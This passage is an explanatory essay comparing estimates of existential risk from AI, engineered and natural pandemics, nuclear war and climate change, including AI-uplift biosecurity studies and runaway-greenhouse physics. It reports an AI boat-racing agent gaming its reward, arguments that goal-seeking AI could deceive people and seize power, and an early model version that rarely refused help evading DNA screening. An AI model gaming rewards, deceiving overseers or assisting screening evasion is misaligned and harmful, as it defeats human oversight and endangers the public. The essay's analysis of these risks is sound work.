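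Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, called the concern "very much a fringe argument" and said that people working in the field did not share it. Ord replied by naming researchers who did, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Shane Legg, chief scientist of the AI company DeepMind. Their support doesn't show that the concern was correct. Fodor doubted that AI researchers had any special knowledge of the matter, because they are trained to build particular systems and earlier generations had been far too optimistic about how soon machines would match people.

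### What AI systems could do by 2019

AI improved quickly while this argument was developing. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the main annual contest in image recognition. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for about 15% of the images, compared with 26% for the runner-up. In 2015 DeepMind described a system that learned to play 49 Atari games from only the score and the pixels on the screen. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one.

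In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero produced the result that impressed Ord most. It went from novice to grandmaster at chess in four hours, without studying human games. The same algorithm became far better than any human at Go within eight hours. This was evidence that a learning system can pass through the range of human ability very quickly, and that progress does not naturally stop at the human level.

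But AlphaZero didn't improve itself in Good's sense. People designed its learning method, and becoming better at Go did not make it better at designing AI. It also practised by playing millions of games against itself under fixed rules, and nobody can practise running a country that way.

Ord called the Atari system a "proof of concept for artificial general agents". Fodor thought this was a gross overstatement, because Atari games offer few possible actions, show nearly everything on the screen and keep an exact score. The system's record supports some of his caution. It played some games far better than people, but scored nothing at *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player must do many things correctly before earning any points. But language models have since done much to overcome several limits of deep learning that Fodor listed, such as its failure to generalise beyond a single task.

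One experiment bears more directly on goals. In 2016 OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game in which hitting targets earned points. The boat learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. It still scored about 20% more than human players. This is a small, clear case of a system pursuing the reward its designers wrote rather than the result they wanted, as Ord's argument predicts. The system's behavior was easy to see, though, and its designers could simply change the reward.

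Between 2012 and 2019, researchers learned a good deal about how fast AI was advancing and a little about how reward functions can fail. They had almost no evidence about whether a capable system would seek power, and none about whether one could defeat humanity. Ord wrote that no system of the time could do any of the things in his takeover scenario.

### The lists of 2012 to 2015

AI moved up the lists unevenly. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) named advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence as sources of significant risk but did not rank them. He said estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had studied the subject. The only survey he cited was the 2008 questionnaire he had run with Sandberg.

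Two years later, Sandberg (2014), in *The five biggest threats to human existence*, numbered his entries as follows:

1. Nuclear war
2. Bioengineered pandemic
3. Superintelligence
4. Nanotechnology
5. Unknown unknowns

Sandberg lists AI third, but he never says that the numbers show an order of likelihood. Nuclear war's first place is deliberate, since he calls it "still the biggest threat to our continued existence", but the order of the next three is uncertain. He wrote that nobody could judge the likelihood of existential risk from nanotechnology, and that superintelligence was the threat most likely to "either be massive or just a mirage". He may therefore have had no single place in mind for AI.

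Even the first-place ranking of nuclear war is hard to compare with later lists, because Sandberg estimated the chance of a war rather than the chance of extinction. He assumed that a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis might happen once in 69 years and would have a one-in-three chance of becoming a nuclear war, which gives about 1 in 200 a year. He compared this risk with the natural extinction rate of mammals, roughly one in a million a year, although he also said that hundreds of millions of deaths would not make a war existential. A ranking by the chance of extinction would also need an estimate of the chance that nobody survives the war and the nuclear winter after it.

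In February 2015 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, published a longer list with numbers, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015). It covers risks with a possible "infinite impact", meaning that civilisation collapses and never recovers or that all human life ends. It leaves out threats whose impact was too limited, threats that other entries already covered, and threats that nobody could do anything about, such as nearby gamma-ray bursts.

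The table gives eight of their estimates for the next hundred years, as Aird (2020) recorded them from the appendix to Beard and colleagues' review.

| Risk | Chance of "infinite impact" within 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI | 0–10% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.01% |
| Extreme climate change | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.005% |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.00013% |
| Global pandemic | 0.0001% |
| Synthetic biology | 0.0001% |
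| Supervolcano | 0.00003% |

The figure for synthetic biology may be a copying error, since it is the same as the one for pandemics. The other four risks were ecological catastrophe, collapse of the global system, bad global governance and unknown consequences.

AI is the only entry with a range, 0 to 10%, so its rank depends on which figure is used. At 10%, AI is 1,000 times as likely as nanotechnology or climate change to end civilisation, and at 0% it comes last. The midpoint, 5%, puts it far ahead. But a range that starts at zero suggests that Pamlin and Armstrong couldn't estimate the risk, and they called all their figures "placeholder estimates". Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the chapter on the twelve risks, had been much gloomier in a 2014 interview. Aird records that he put the chance of humanity not surviving AI at between a third and a half, and said that the number "fluctuates a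 lot". Part of the gap may be because the interview seems to have been about what happens once AI arrives, while the report's figure also covers the possibility that it doesn't arrive within a century.

Nanotechnology shares second place among these eight, still ahead of nuclear war. Five years later, Ord did not give it a separate row in his table.

### Ord's table

*The Precipice* gave separate figures for more risks than any earlier source. The figures are for existential catastrophe, not extinction alone. The percentages in the last column are rounded.

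| Source of risk | Chance by 2120 | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **Total natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01%** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
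| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| **Total man-made risk** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |
| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |

Ord counted naturally arising pandemics among the man-made risks because farming, crowded cities and air travel affect how diseases arise and spread. The totals allow for some response from humanity. He thought the total would be about twice as high if people took no serious action.

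Natural risks are rated low partly because humanity has survived them for so long. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used only the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction were 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had about a 10% chance of lasting that long. If it were 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been less than one in a million. They concluded that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year and probably below 1 in 87,000, or about 0.1% per century. Nobody can make this calculation for AI or engineered diseases, because they have no such history.

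Ord told 80,000 Hours that this contrast explains much of his table. More precedent means more evidence that a risk is low, so the newest technologies keep the highest figures. He added that these figures could also change the most, because a little new evidence would shift them a lot. Errors are easier to catch in figures based on data than in the 1 in 10 for AI, which readers have no similar data to check against. For example, The Precipice's *Errata* correct the frequency of the largest eruptions from one in 80,000 years to one in 800,000.

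In the table's caption, Ord wrote that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if the AI estimate is three times too high and the nuclear war estimate three times too low, AI stays well above nuclear war. Its lead over engineered pandemics is less secure, since dividing the AI estimate by three would make it equal to the central estimate for pandemics. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird found even a factor of three surprisingly precise for such a subject.

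Aird also noticed how large the two vaguest rows are. "Other man-made risks", at 2%, covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. If those five shared the 2% equally, each would have 0.4%, four times the figure for nuclear war. Ord must therefore have thought at least one of them more dangerous than nuclear war or climate change, and nanotechnology is a plausible candidate. It may have ranked above risks that had their own rows in 2020, even though it was no longer listed separately. For unforeseen risks, Ord reasoned that people fifty or a hundred years ago would have had great difficulty predicting what now seem the greatest dangers.

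A table of separate causes can also understate things that make many catastrophes more likely, which Ord calls risk factors. He guessed that removing the chance of war between great powers would cut total existential risk by about a tenth, because such a war, or the threat of one, might lead countries to develop dangerous AI or pathogens that they would otherwise avoid. A tenth of the total is roughly 1.7 percentage points, 17 times his figure for nuclear war. Had he ranked risk factors alongside risks, great-power war would have come just below the "other man-made risks" row.

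### How Ord reached 1 in 10

Ord explained the AI figure to 80,000 Hours as the product of two numbers. He gave a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80% chance that humanity would remain in charge of its future if they did:

0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 10%

Ord based the 50% on his own knowledge of the field and on surveys of AI researchers and the public. The figure depends on how the surveys were worded. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers on average gave even odds that AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. Fodor points to a footnote in which Ord reports that a version asking about all occupations gave 2138. If the later date were right, the chance by 2120 would be somewhat below half.

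Ord offered less support for the 20%. He noted that the people trying to make AI safe were finding it extremely difficult and weren't very hopeful. He also argued that someone deciding whether to believe such an extreme claim should start with a reasonable guess, which in this case might be anywhere from 5% to 95%, rather than start near zero and go higher only with proof. Starting near zero, he said, may help scientists avoid false discoveries. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, objected that the same reasoning would make people worry most about whatever they knew least about. Ord agreed that ignorance alone was not enough. He said he would be much less concerned without the arguments that intelligence gave humans their power and that deceiving people can help goal-seeking systems achieve their goals.

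Fodor used the same 50% for the arrival of advanced AI. He then gave a 10% chance to each of three further steps: that the AI could take over, that it would have a reason to, and that it would cause extinction or keep control permanently:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.05%

Fodor's figure is 200 times lower than Ord's, entirely because Ord gives a 20% chance that things go permanently wrong after the AI arrives and Fodor gives 0.1%. Fodor's method lets readers see each assumption, but splitting almost any event into several steps and calling each one unlikely will produce a small number. If each step had a 50% chance instead, the answer would be about 6%. The steps may also be closely connected, since an AI with a strong reason to take over would work harder to become able to do so and to keep control afterwards. Fodor said that nobody should take his numbers very seriously.

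Ord said that an estimate of 2% for AI wasn't very different from his own and would hardly change what people should do. It would, however, move AI from first place to below engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks, tied with the "other" row.

The scope of "unaligned AI" is also unclear. Aird distinguishes between a system that pursues its own goals, one that makes a catastrophic mistake while trying to obey, and one that obeys a tyrant. Ord's chapter concentrates on a system that seizes power, but it also mentions deliberate misuse, which no other row in the table clearly covers. Someone who counted only systems that pursue their own goals might give a lower figure than Ord without disagreeing with him.

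Ord's 1 in 10 estimate includes outcomes in which people survive but have no say in their future. "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk," he told 80,000 Hours. He thought an AI that went badly wrong might not want to kill everyone, because humans could be the most interesting thing it had access to. In 2002, Bostrom had listed such outcomes separately from extinction, among his shrieks.

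### What changed after 2008

Setting Ord's figures beside the 2008 survey shows that AI rose less than its change of place suggests.

| Risk | 2008 survey: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 5% | Part of a 2% row |
| Engineered pandemics | 2% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.05% | 0.01% |
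| Total | 19% | 17% |

The estimate for AI doubled from 5% in the 2008 survey to 10% in Ord's 2020 figures, but Ord included catastrophes short of extinction and covered a longer period. If half of his AI catastrophes left no survivors, his figure for extinction would be 5%, the same as the survey's median. The estimate for AI was 2.5 times the estimate for an engineered pandemic in 2008 and 3 times in 2020, a small difference for estimates this rough. AI tied with nanotechnology for first place in 2008 and would have ranked first alone if nanotechnology had been left out.

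The estimate for nuclear war fell by a much larger factor than the estimate for AI rose. Ord's figure for nuclear war is a tenth of the survey's, even though his broader question should have raised it. AI went from five times the risk of nuclear war to a hundred times, mostly because the estimate for nuclear war was lower.

Deep learning played a smaller part in AI's rise than its timing suggests, because respondents to the 2008 survey had already tied AI for first when neural networks were out of fashion. The results from AlexNet to AlphaZero did give good reason to expect advanced AI sooner, and they made the argument for AI risk easier to take seriously. The influence of community focus is hard to separate from that of the results or the argument, because Bostrom, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ord all worked at the Oxford institute that had run the 2008 survey. Pamlin and Armstrong also thanked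 Ord, among others, for his help in 2015. The rankings that put AI first by 2020 therefore came largely from one group of colleagues who had been discussing the same argument for years.

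## Pandemic estimates before and after COVID-19

Ord had finished the text of *The Precipice* when COVID-19 appeared in late 2019, so his table gives his view of pandemic risk before the worst pandemic in a hundred years. COVID-19 need not have raised estimates of biological risk, because the chance of a deadly pandemic, the chance that a pandemic ends humanity and the attention that pandemics receive can each change without the others. People learned a good deal from COVID-19 about how governments cope with an outbreak, but almost nothing about whether a disease could kill everyone.

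### Why engineered pathogens ranked above natural ones

The best-known rankings from before 2020 put the extinction risk from engineered pandemics far above the risk from natural ones, 40 times as high in the 2008 Oxford survey and more than 300 times as high in Ord's table. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) explain the reasoning in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. Deadlier diseases often spread less easily, so evolution tends not to produce diseases that are extreme in both respects. Some diseases kill nearly everyone who goes untreated and others have reached nearly every human community, but no known disease does both. Biotechnology might make it possible to combine these properties, and a few people might be motivated to do so.

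Humanity's record of survival limits only the estimates of natural risks. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues extended their calculation to the whole genus *Homo*, which is much older than *Homo sapiens*, and found that the yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes was probably less than 1 in 870,000, or about 0.01% per century. Ord estimated the risk from natural pandemics alone at about 0.01% per century, which is consistent with this limit only if modern life has made them more dangerous.

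### The 2017 models

Millett and Snyder-Beattie needed a rough probability of extinction by disease to judge whether preventing it was a good use of biosecurity money. They took one estimate from the 2008 survey and calculated the others.

For accidents and misuse in research, they began with a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. It had put the yearly chance that an accident in the United States would start a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied by four on the assumption that the United States does a quarter of the relevant research. The result was a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of such a pandemic each year. Finally, they assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would be existential. At the top of the range this gives:

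0.8% × 1/10,000 = 0.00008% per year

For terrorism and war they used a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. For terrorist attacks with biological and chemical weapons, that factor is about three, so an attack with 1,000 casualties is about 30 times rarer than an attack with one. Extended to 5 billion deaths, the pattern gives:

(5,000,000,000)^−0.5 ≈ 0.000014

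With one attack a year and a one-in-ten chance that a disaster on this scale leads to extinction, the yearly risk is about 1.4 in a million. The same calculation for wars assumes that a new war starts every two years and that biological weapons would account for a tenth of the worst wars. The table converts these yearly figures into risks per century.

| Method | Extinction risk per century |
|---|---|
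| 2008 survey (risk by 2100) | 2% |
| Terrorism, from the power law | 0.014% |
| Warfare, from the power law | 0.005% |
| Research accidents and misuse | 0.00016% to 0.008% |

The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest. Each calculated figure includes a step that Millett and Snyder-Beattie had to guess, so the calculations are less objective than they look beside the survey. They called the 1 in 10,000 probability "somewhat arbitrary", and if they had chosen 1 in 100, the top of the research range would have been 0.8% per century, not far below the survey's 2%. They also had to extrapolate the power law for terrorism from attacks with at most thousands of casualties to one that kills most of humanity.

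They described the models as conservative because past events can't reflect technology that might make advanced biological weapons much easier to build. Ord's 3.3% is more than 200 times their terrorism figure, largely because the models leave out future technology, which worried him most.

### Could a disease kill everyone?

Thorstad disputed both of Ord's pandemic figures in *Exaggerating the risks*, a series of blog posts. He pointed out that many of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates are orders of magnitude below those of leading effective altruists, and he found little credible support even for the lower estimates. He argued that past pandemics show how resilient civilisation is. Ord had described serious weaknesses in how governments control biological research and weapons. Thorstad replied that these weaknesses may increase the risk but don't show that it is anywhere near 1 in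 30, and that such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence.

Arithmetic supports him, because a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of 8 billion people to leave fewer than 5,000, the extinction threshold in the 2022 tournament. One that infected 99% of people and killed 99% of those infected would leave about 160 million. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that people live in a very wide range of environments and can learn about a threat and respond to it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list several Native American peoples who suffered catastrophic losses from European diseases. The worst hit, the Western Abenaki, lost 98% of their population. Disease has driven species extinct, but these were mainly amphibians, and the only mammal they mention is a rat on Christmas Island.

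Ord's defenders can reply that his figure covers permanent collapse as well as extinction. This difference explains part of the gap between Ord's and Fodor's estimates. Fodor's *Critical review of The Precipice* also argued that Ord had overestimated the risk from engineered pandemics. But a world of 160 million people would have roughly as many people as some estimates give for two thousand years ago, and it would inherit libraries and tools, so Ord's defenders would still need to argue separately that a collapse would be permanent.

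A better reply is that historical diseases evolved naturally, so they don't show what people could make. This weakens any argument from past pandemics, though it doesn't show that anyone will make something worse.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also argue that uncertainty is no reason for reassurance. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a model gives a risk of 0.014%, but there is a 5% chance that the model is badly wrong and the true risk is 2%, the overall risk is about 0.11%, eight times the model's estimate. Most of that total comes from the chance that the model is wrong, yet it is still only about a thirtieth of Ord's figure. Reaching his 1 in 30 requires believing that the technology will be both available and used, and Thorstad is right that Ord's evidence for this is thin.

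### What COVID-19 changed

Ord returned to his estimates in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. His is the clearest case of one person judging pandemic risk before and after COVID-19. Some of what he had seen was discouraging. He had expected humanity to unite against an obvious common threat, and it did for a few months before dividing along the usual national and political lines. He had held the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in very high regard, but thought they fell short. Research that makes pathogens more dangerous continued much as before.

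Other developments were encouraging. Experts had expected a vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within one. Newer sequencing methods can identify an unfamiliar pathogen in a sample from a patient or waste water, perhaps before anyone has symptoms. Ord was also hopeful about cleaner indoor air, which would help against engineered as well as natural diseases without requiring people to change their behaviour much.

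He concluded that there was "no clear direction for the overall risk" from pandemics. He gave no new number, explaining that his original figures were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had changed much. The rounding was so coarse that the risk could have risen or fallen by half without changing the figure.

COVID-19 should have modestly raised estimates of how often deadly pandemics happen. The median estimate in the 2008 survey was a 60% chance that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people by 2100. That is equivalent to about 1% a year, or 11% over twelve years, so a pandemic of that size by 2020 was not very surprising. COVID-19 was also much smaller than the disasters in most rankings. Ord put its death toll at more than 25 million, or about 0.3% of humanity, whereas the 2022 tournament counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed more than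 10%.

Ord said that credible investigations were about evenly split on whether COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory. Proof that it had would make the lower end of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range for research pandemics hard to defend. The chance of such an accident in any given decade is about 0.16% at the lower rate of 0.016% a year, and nearly 8% at the upper rate of 0.8%, so proof of a leak would favour the upper rate by about 50 to 1. But even the upper rate leads to an existential risk of only 0.008% per century in their model, because a leak would not change the assumption that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics causes an existential catastrophe.

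The surveys show no rise in estimates of extinction risk from pandemics. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that biorisk experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median extinction risk of 1% from an engineered pathogen and 0.01% from a natural one, compared with 2% and 0.05% in 2008. The two groups were different people, and the later group's forecasts covered a period 14 years shorter, so the lower medians are weak evidence that estimates fell. They are better evidence that COVID-19 did not cause a large increase.

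The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause extinction was a hundredth of the experts', but their median for one killing more than a tenth of humanity was about a quarter of the experts' (0.8% against 3%). This implies that the experts thought roughly one such catastrophe in three would cause extinction, and the superforecasters one in 80. Most of their disagreement is therefore about whether the last survivors would die, which Thorstad and Ord also dispute and which COVID-19 was not nearly deadly enough to test.

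The tournament's entrants expected pandemic risk to change because of future developments. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts their forecasts into yearly risks of pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity. The domain experts expected the yearly risk from engineered pandemics to nearly double between the 2020s and the period from 2030 to 2050, rising by 0.17 percentage points, and the risk from natural ones to rise by about half, or 0.07 points. Both experts and superforecasters expected the engineered risk to fall again after 2050. One would expect this pattern if dangerous biotechnology spreads before the defences against it catch up.

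Biosecurity specialists had expected COVID-19 to set off a burst of spending followed by years of neglect. Ord observed that the burst never came, and that the sums for future pandemics were disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. According to 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, relatively few people in biosecurity work specifically on catastrophic or engineered pandemics. One of the larger recent commitments was a response to AI. In 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

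### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024 the biologist Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published a warning in the journal *Science* about a hazard that earlier rankings had not listed. Many of the molecules of life exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known organisms use the same form of each main type. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The group feared that immune systems might not recognise it, and that the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. They thought building one was at least a decade away, and argued that nobody should try without strong evidence that it would be safe.

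The warning bears on Thorstad's argument because a mirror bacterium might infect plants and animals as well as people, and might persist in the environment. A remote village that escaped a disease spread from person to person could still lose its crops to mirror bacteria. They are also the closest thing in mainstream biology to the tough artificial "bacteria" Drexler described in 1986. But the group gave no probability of extinction, and much of its case is inference about an organism that doesn't exist. Nobody can yet say where mirror bacteria belong in a ranking, or whether they should count as an engineered pandemic or have their own entry.

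### AI and the yearly risk of an epidemic

Estimates of AI's effect on biological risk mostly concern disasters far smaller than extinction. The largest study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then repeated the forecast under 13 assumptions about what AI systems could do and others about safeguards.

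| Assumption | Experts' median yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards would therefore remove almost 90% of the increase. They are measures to stop users from bypassing an AI system's restrictions, and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. The participants also had to assume that the leading models were proprietary, so the result provides little information about a world in which anyone can download an equally capable model and remove its restrictions.

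Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a yearly risk of 1.5%. But when the institute later surveyed 77 experts and superforecasters, the median for a similar question was still 0.3%. The second group may have been less worried, or people may overestimate how much a test result will change their minds.

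An epidemic with 100,000 deaths would have about 1/250 of the deaths that Ord attributed to COVID-19, so estimating extinction risk from such epidemics takes another extrapolation. If the power law for terrorism held, about one in 220 of them would kill more than 5 billion people. If one in ten of those then led to extinction, a 1.5% yearly risk of such an epidemic would imply an extinction risk of about 0.07% per century. This is five times what the baseline implies, but about a fiftieth of Ord's estimate. The calculation also assumes that AI would make small and enormous epidemics more likely by the same factor, which nobody has shown.

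A randomised trial has since tested how much AI helps beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model parts of the work of making a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers turned off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, which is not a significant difference.

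So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit. The results were consistent with AI multiplying the success rate by anything from about 0.25 to 2.6. People with AI tended to get further through the procedures. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though this estimate was also uncertain. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

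*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, reported a much larger effect. Access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17% on biology questions that could be answered at a computer. The difference between this result and the laboratory trial's may arise because laboratory work depends on practical skill that nobody can acquire from text. It may also arise because the AI models in the trial often gave incorrect advice, which SecureBio and the research organisation RAND found when they read the transcripts, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Better models could give more accurate advice, so the trial's result may not hold for systems released after mid-2025.

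The trial also let researchers compare forecasters' answers to the same question before and after they saw new evidence. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the 77 forecasters' median prediction was that 12% of people without AI and 27% of people with it would complete the core tasks. The virologists among them were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the real results and re-estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

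That is a sensible response to a surprising but limited experiment. The forecasters also said their median for an outbreak would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, against 5% of those without. So they expected a fivefold gain in beginners' success to roughly double the risk, presumably because most people who could cause an outbreak don't want to, and because skilled people can already cause one without AI.

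AI companies make a different kind of judgement when they decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. OpenAI's High threshold for biology covers models that could meaningfully help beginners create known threats, while its Critical threshold covers models that could help create new and highly dangerous ones. In *ChatGPT agent*, which documents a system released in July 2025, OpenAI treated the system as High as a precaution, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system met that threshold. Hong and colleagues were running their trial that summer. Their result doesn't conflict with OpenAI's decision, because the trial measured average performance in one setting.

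In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again rated its newest models High for biology. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the decision in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thought the models probably did not deserve a Critical rating but was not confident of this. OpenAI had asked two experts in pandemic science to test whether the stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, could come up with new threats when given only minimal prompts. They judged it weak at this (reproduced in Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

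SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) likewise describes mixed changes from earlier models rather than a clear jump in biological ability. But it also reports that, with the outer layer of filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI corrected this only after SecureBio reported it. Versions with the full safeguards refused such requests throughout. The forecasting study's 0.4% figure depends on protections of this kind working in every release.

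### Counting a pandemic that AI made possible

In his 2024 talk, Ord discussed terrorists getting help from language models as a pandemic risk rather than an AI risk. He thought this help sped up an existing trend of less skilled people gaining access to biotechnology, rather than creating a new kind of risk. Counting the same disasters under AI can change the rankings of both pandemics and AI.

Ord's 2020 figures were 10% for AI and 3.3% for engineered pandemics. If half of the pandemic risk depended on help from AI and were counted as AI risk, AI would rise to 11.7% and engineered pandemics would fall to 1.7%, below Ord's row for "other man-made risks". If instead the AI used a pathogen to defeat humanity in two-fifths of Ord's AI catastrophes, and those were classified by what kills people, AI would fall to 6% and pandemics would rank first at 7.3%. The combined risk is 13.3% in both cases.

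Someone compiling a ranking could classify a disaster by who chose to cause it. An attack by a terrorist who consulted a chatbot would then fall under pandemics, and a disease that an AI released for its own purposes would fall under AI. But this rule doesn't clearly classify a laboratory accident in a project that AI had planned and people had approved.

Asking which technology made the difference also doesn't settle whether to count these epidemics under AI or biotechnology. In the forecasting study, the yearly risk rises from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matches the virologists, so four-fifths of the risk would disappear without that ability. Most of the 1.5% would presumably also disappear without modern biotechnology. The two shares add up to well over 100% because many of these epidemics would require both technologies, so removing either would prevent them. This overlap is useful for governments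 to know about, since they can screen DNA orders, restrict AI systems or do both, but a ranking that counts each disaster only once can't show it.

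## Climate change and nuclear war in extinction terms

Ord's 2020 table gives climate change and nuclear war each a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, a hundredth of his figure for AI. Either could kill hundreds of millions of people, but they rank low because it is hard to explain how either would kill the last survivors, and because rankings usually count their indirect effects under other headings.

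The methane-driven runaway warming that worried Leslie in 1996 was a clear route from climate change to extinction. Bostrom ranked runaway warming last in 2002 because he expected technology to counteract it. That reason leaves open whether such warming is physically possible.

### From emissions to warming

In his 2024 talk, Ord divided the problem of climate change into three questions: how much carbon people will emit, how much warming that carbon will produce, and how much damage the warming will do. Estimating the risk of extinction also requires asking whether anyone would survive that damage.

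To get from carbon to warming, scientists use climate sensitivity, roughly the eventual warming if carbon dioxide (CO2) doubles from its pre-industrial level of about 280 parts per million (ppm). To a good approximation:

warming = sensitivity × log₂(CO2 concentration ÷ 280)

If climate sensitivity is 3°C, a CO2 concentration of 560 ppm eventually causes 3°C of warming, and 1,120 ppm causes 6°C. Going from 3°C to 6°C therefore takes twice as much extra CO2 as going from zero to 3°C.

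Doubling CO2 would cause only about 1.2°C of warming if nothing else changed. The rest comes from feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds. Suppose that for each degree of warming, feedbacks add a further fraction f of a degree. That extra warming sets off more feedback, and the whole series adds up to:

warming from a doubling = 1.2°C ÷ (1 − f)

If f is 0.6, the total is 3°C, and if f is 0.8, it is 6°C. A modest error in f makes a large difference to the answer, which is one reason scientists have found it hard to rule out very high sensitivities. As in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, the process runs away only if each step leads to at least as much again. That requires an f of at least 1, whereas even a sensitivity of 5°C needs an f of only 0.76.

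### What a runaway greenhouse would take

A planet keeps a steady temperature by radiating as much heat as it absorbs. When its surface warms, it normally radiates more, which restores the balance. But each degree of warming lets air hold about 7% more water vapour, which traps heat. If the atmosphere becomes hot and wet enough, the vapour blocks nearly all the radiation from the surface, and only the upper layers, whose temperature hardly changes, radiate to space. The planet then cannot radiate more than roughly 280 to 300 watts per square metre, however hot its surface becomes. If it absorbs more than that, it keeps warming until its oceans have evaporated.

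The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, which is below the threshold for a runaway greenhouse effect. Extra CO2 can't easily close that gap, because it mainly slows the escape of heat rather than increasing the sunlight absorbed. The gap can still narrow, though, because a wetter atmosphere absorbs more sunlight, and so does a planet that has lost bright ice or cloud.

*Climate change and longtermism* (Halstead, 2022) makes the fullest case that people can't trigger a runaway. It is a book-length review written as research for a book on longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. In the models Halstead cites, a runaway requires at least 3,000 ppm of CO2, compared with 415 ppm when he wrote. He estimates that recoverable fossil fuels contain 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon. Adding about 2.1 billion tonnes of carbon to the atmosphere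 raises the concentration by 1 ppm, so burning 3 trillion tonnes would bring it to about 1,800 ppm even if the land and sea absorbed none of it. Some earlier work assumed 10 trillion tonnes, which by the same calculation would bring it to about 5,100 ppm. Halstead's conclusion therefore depends on the revised fuel estimates as well as on atmospheric physics.

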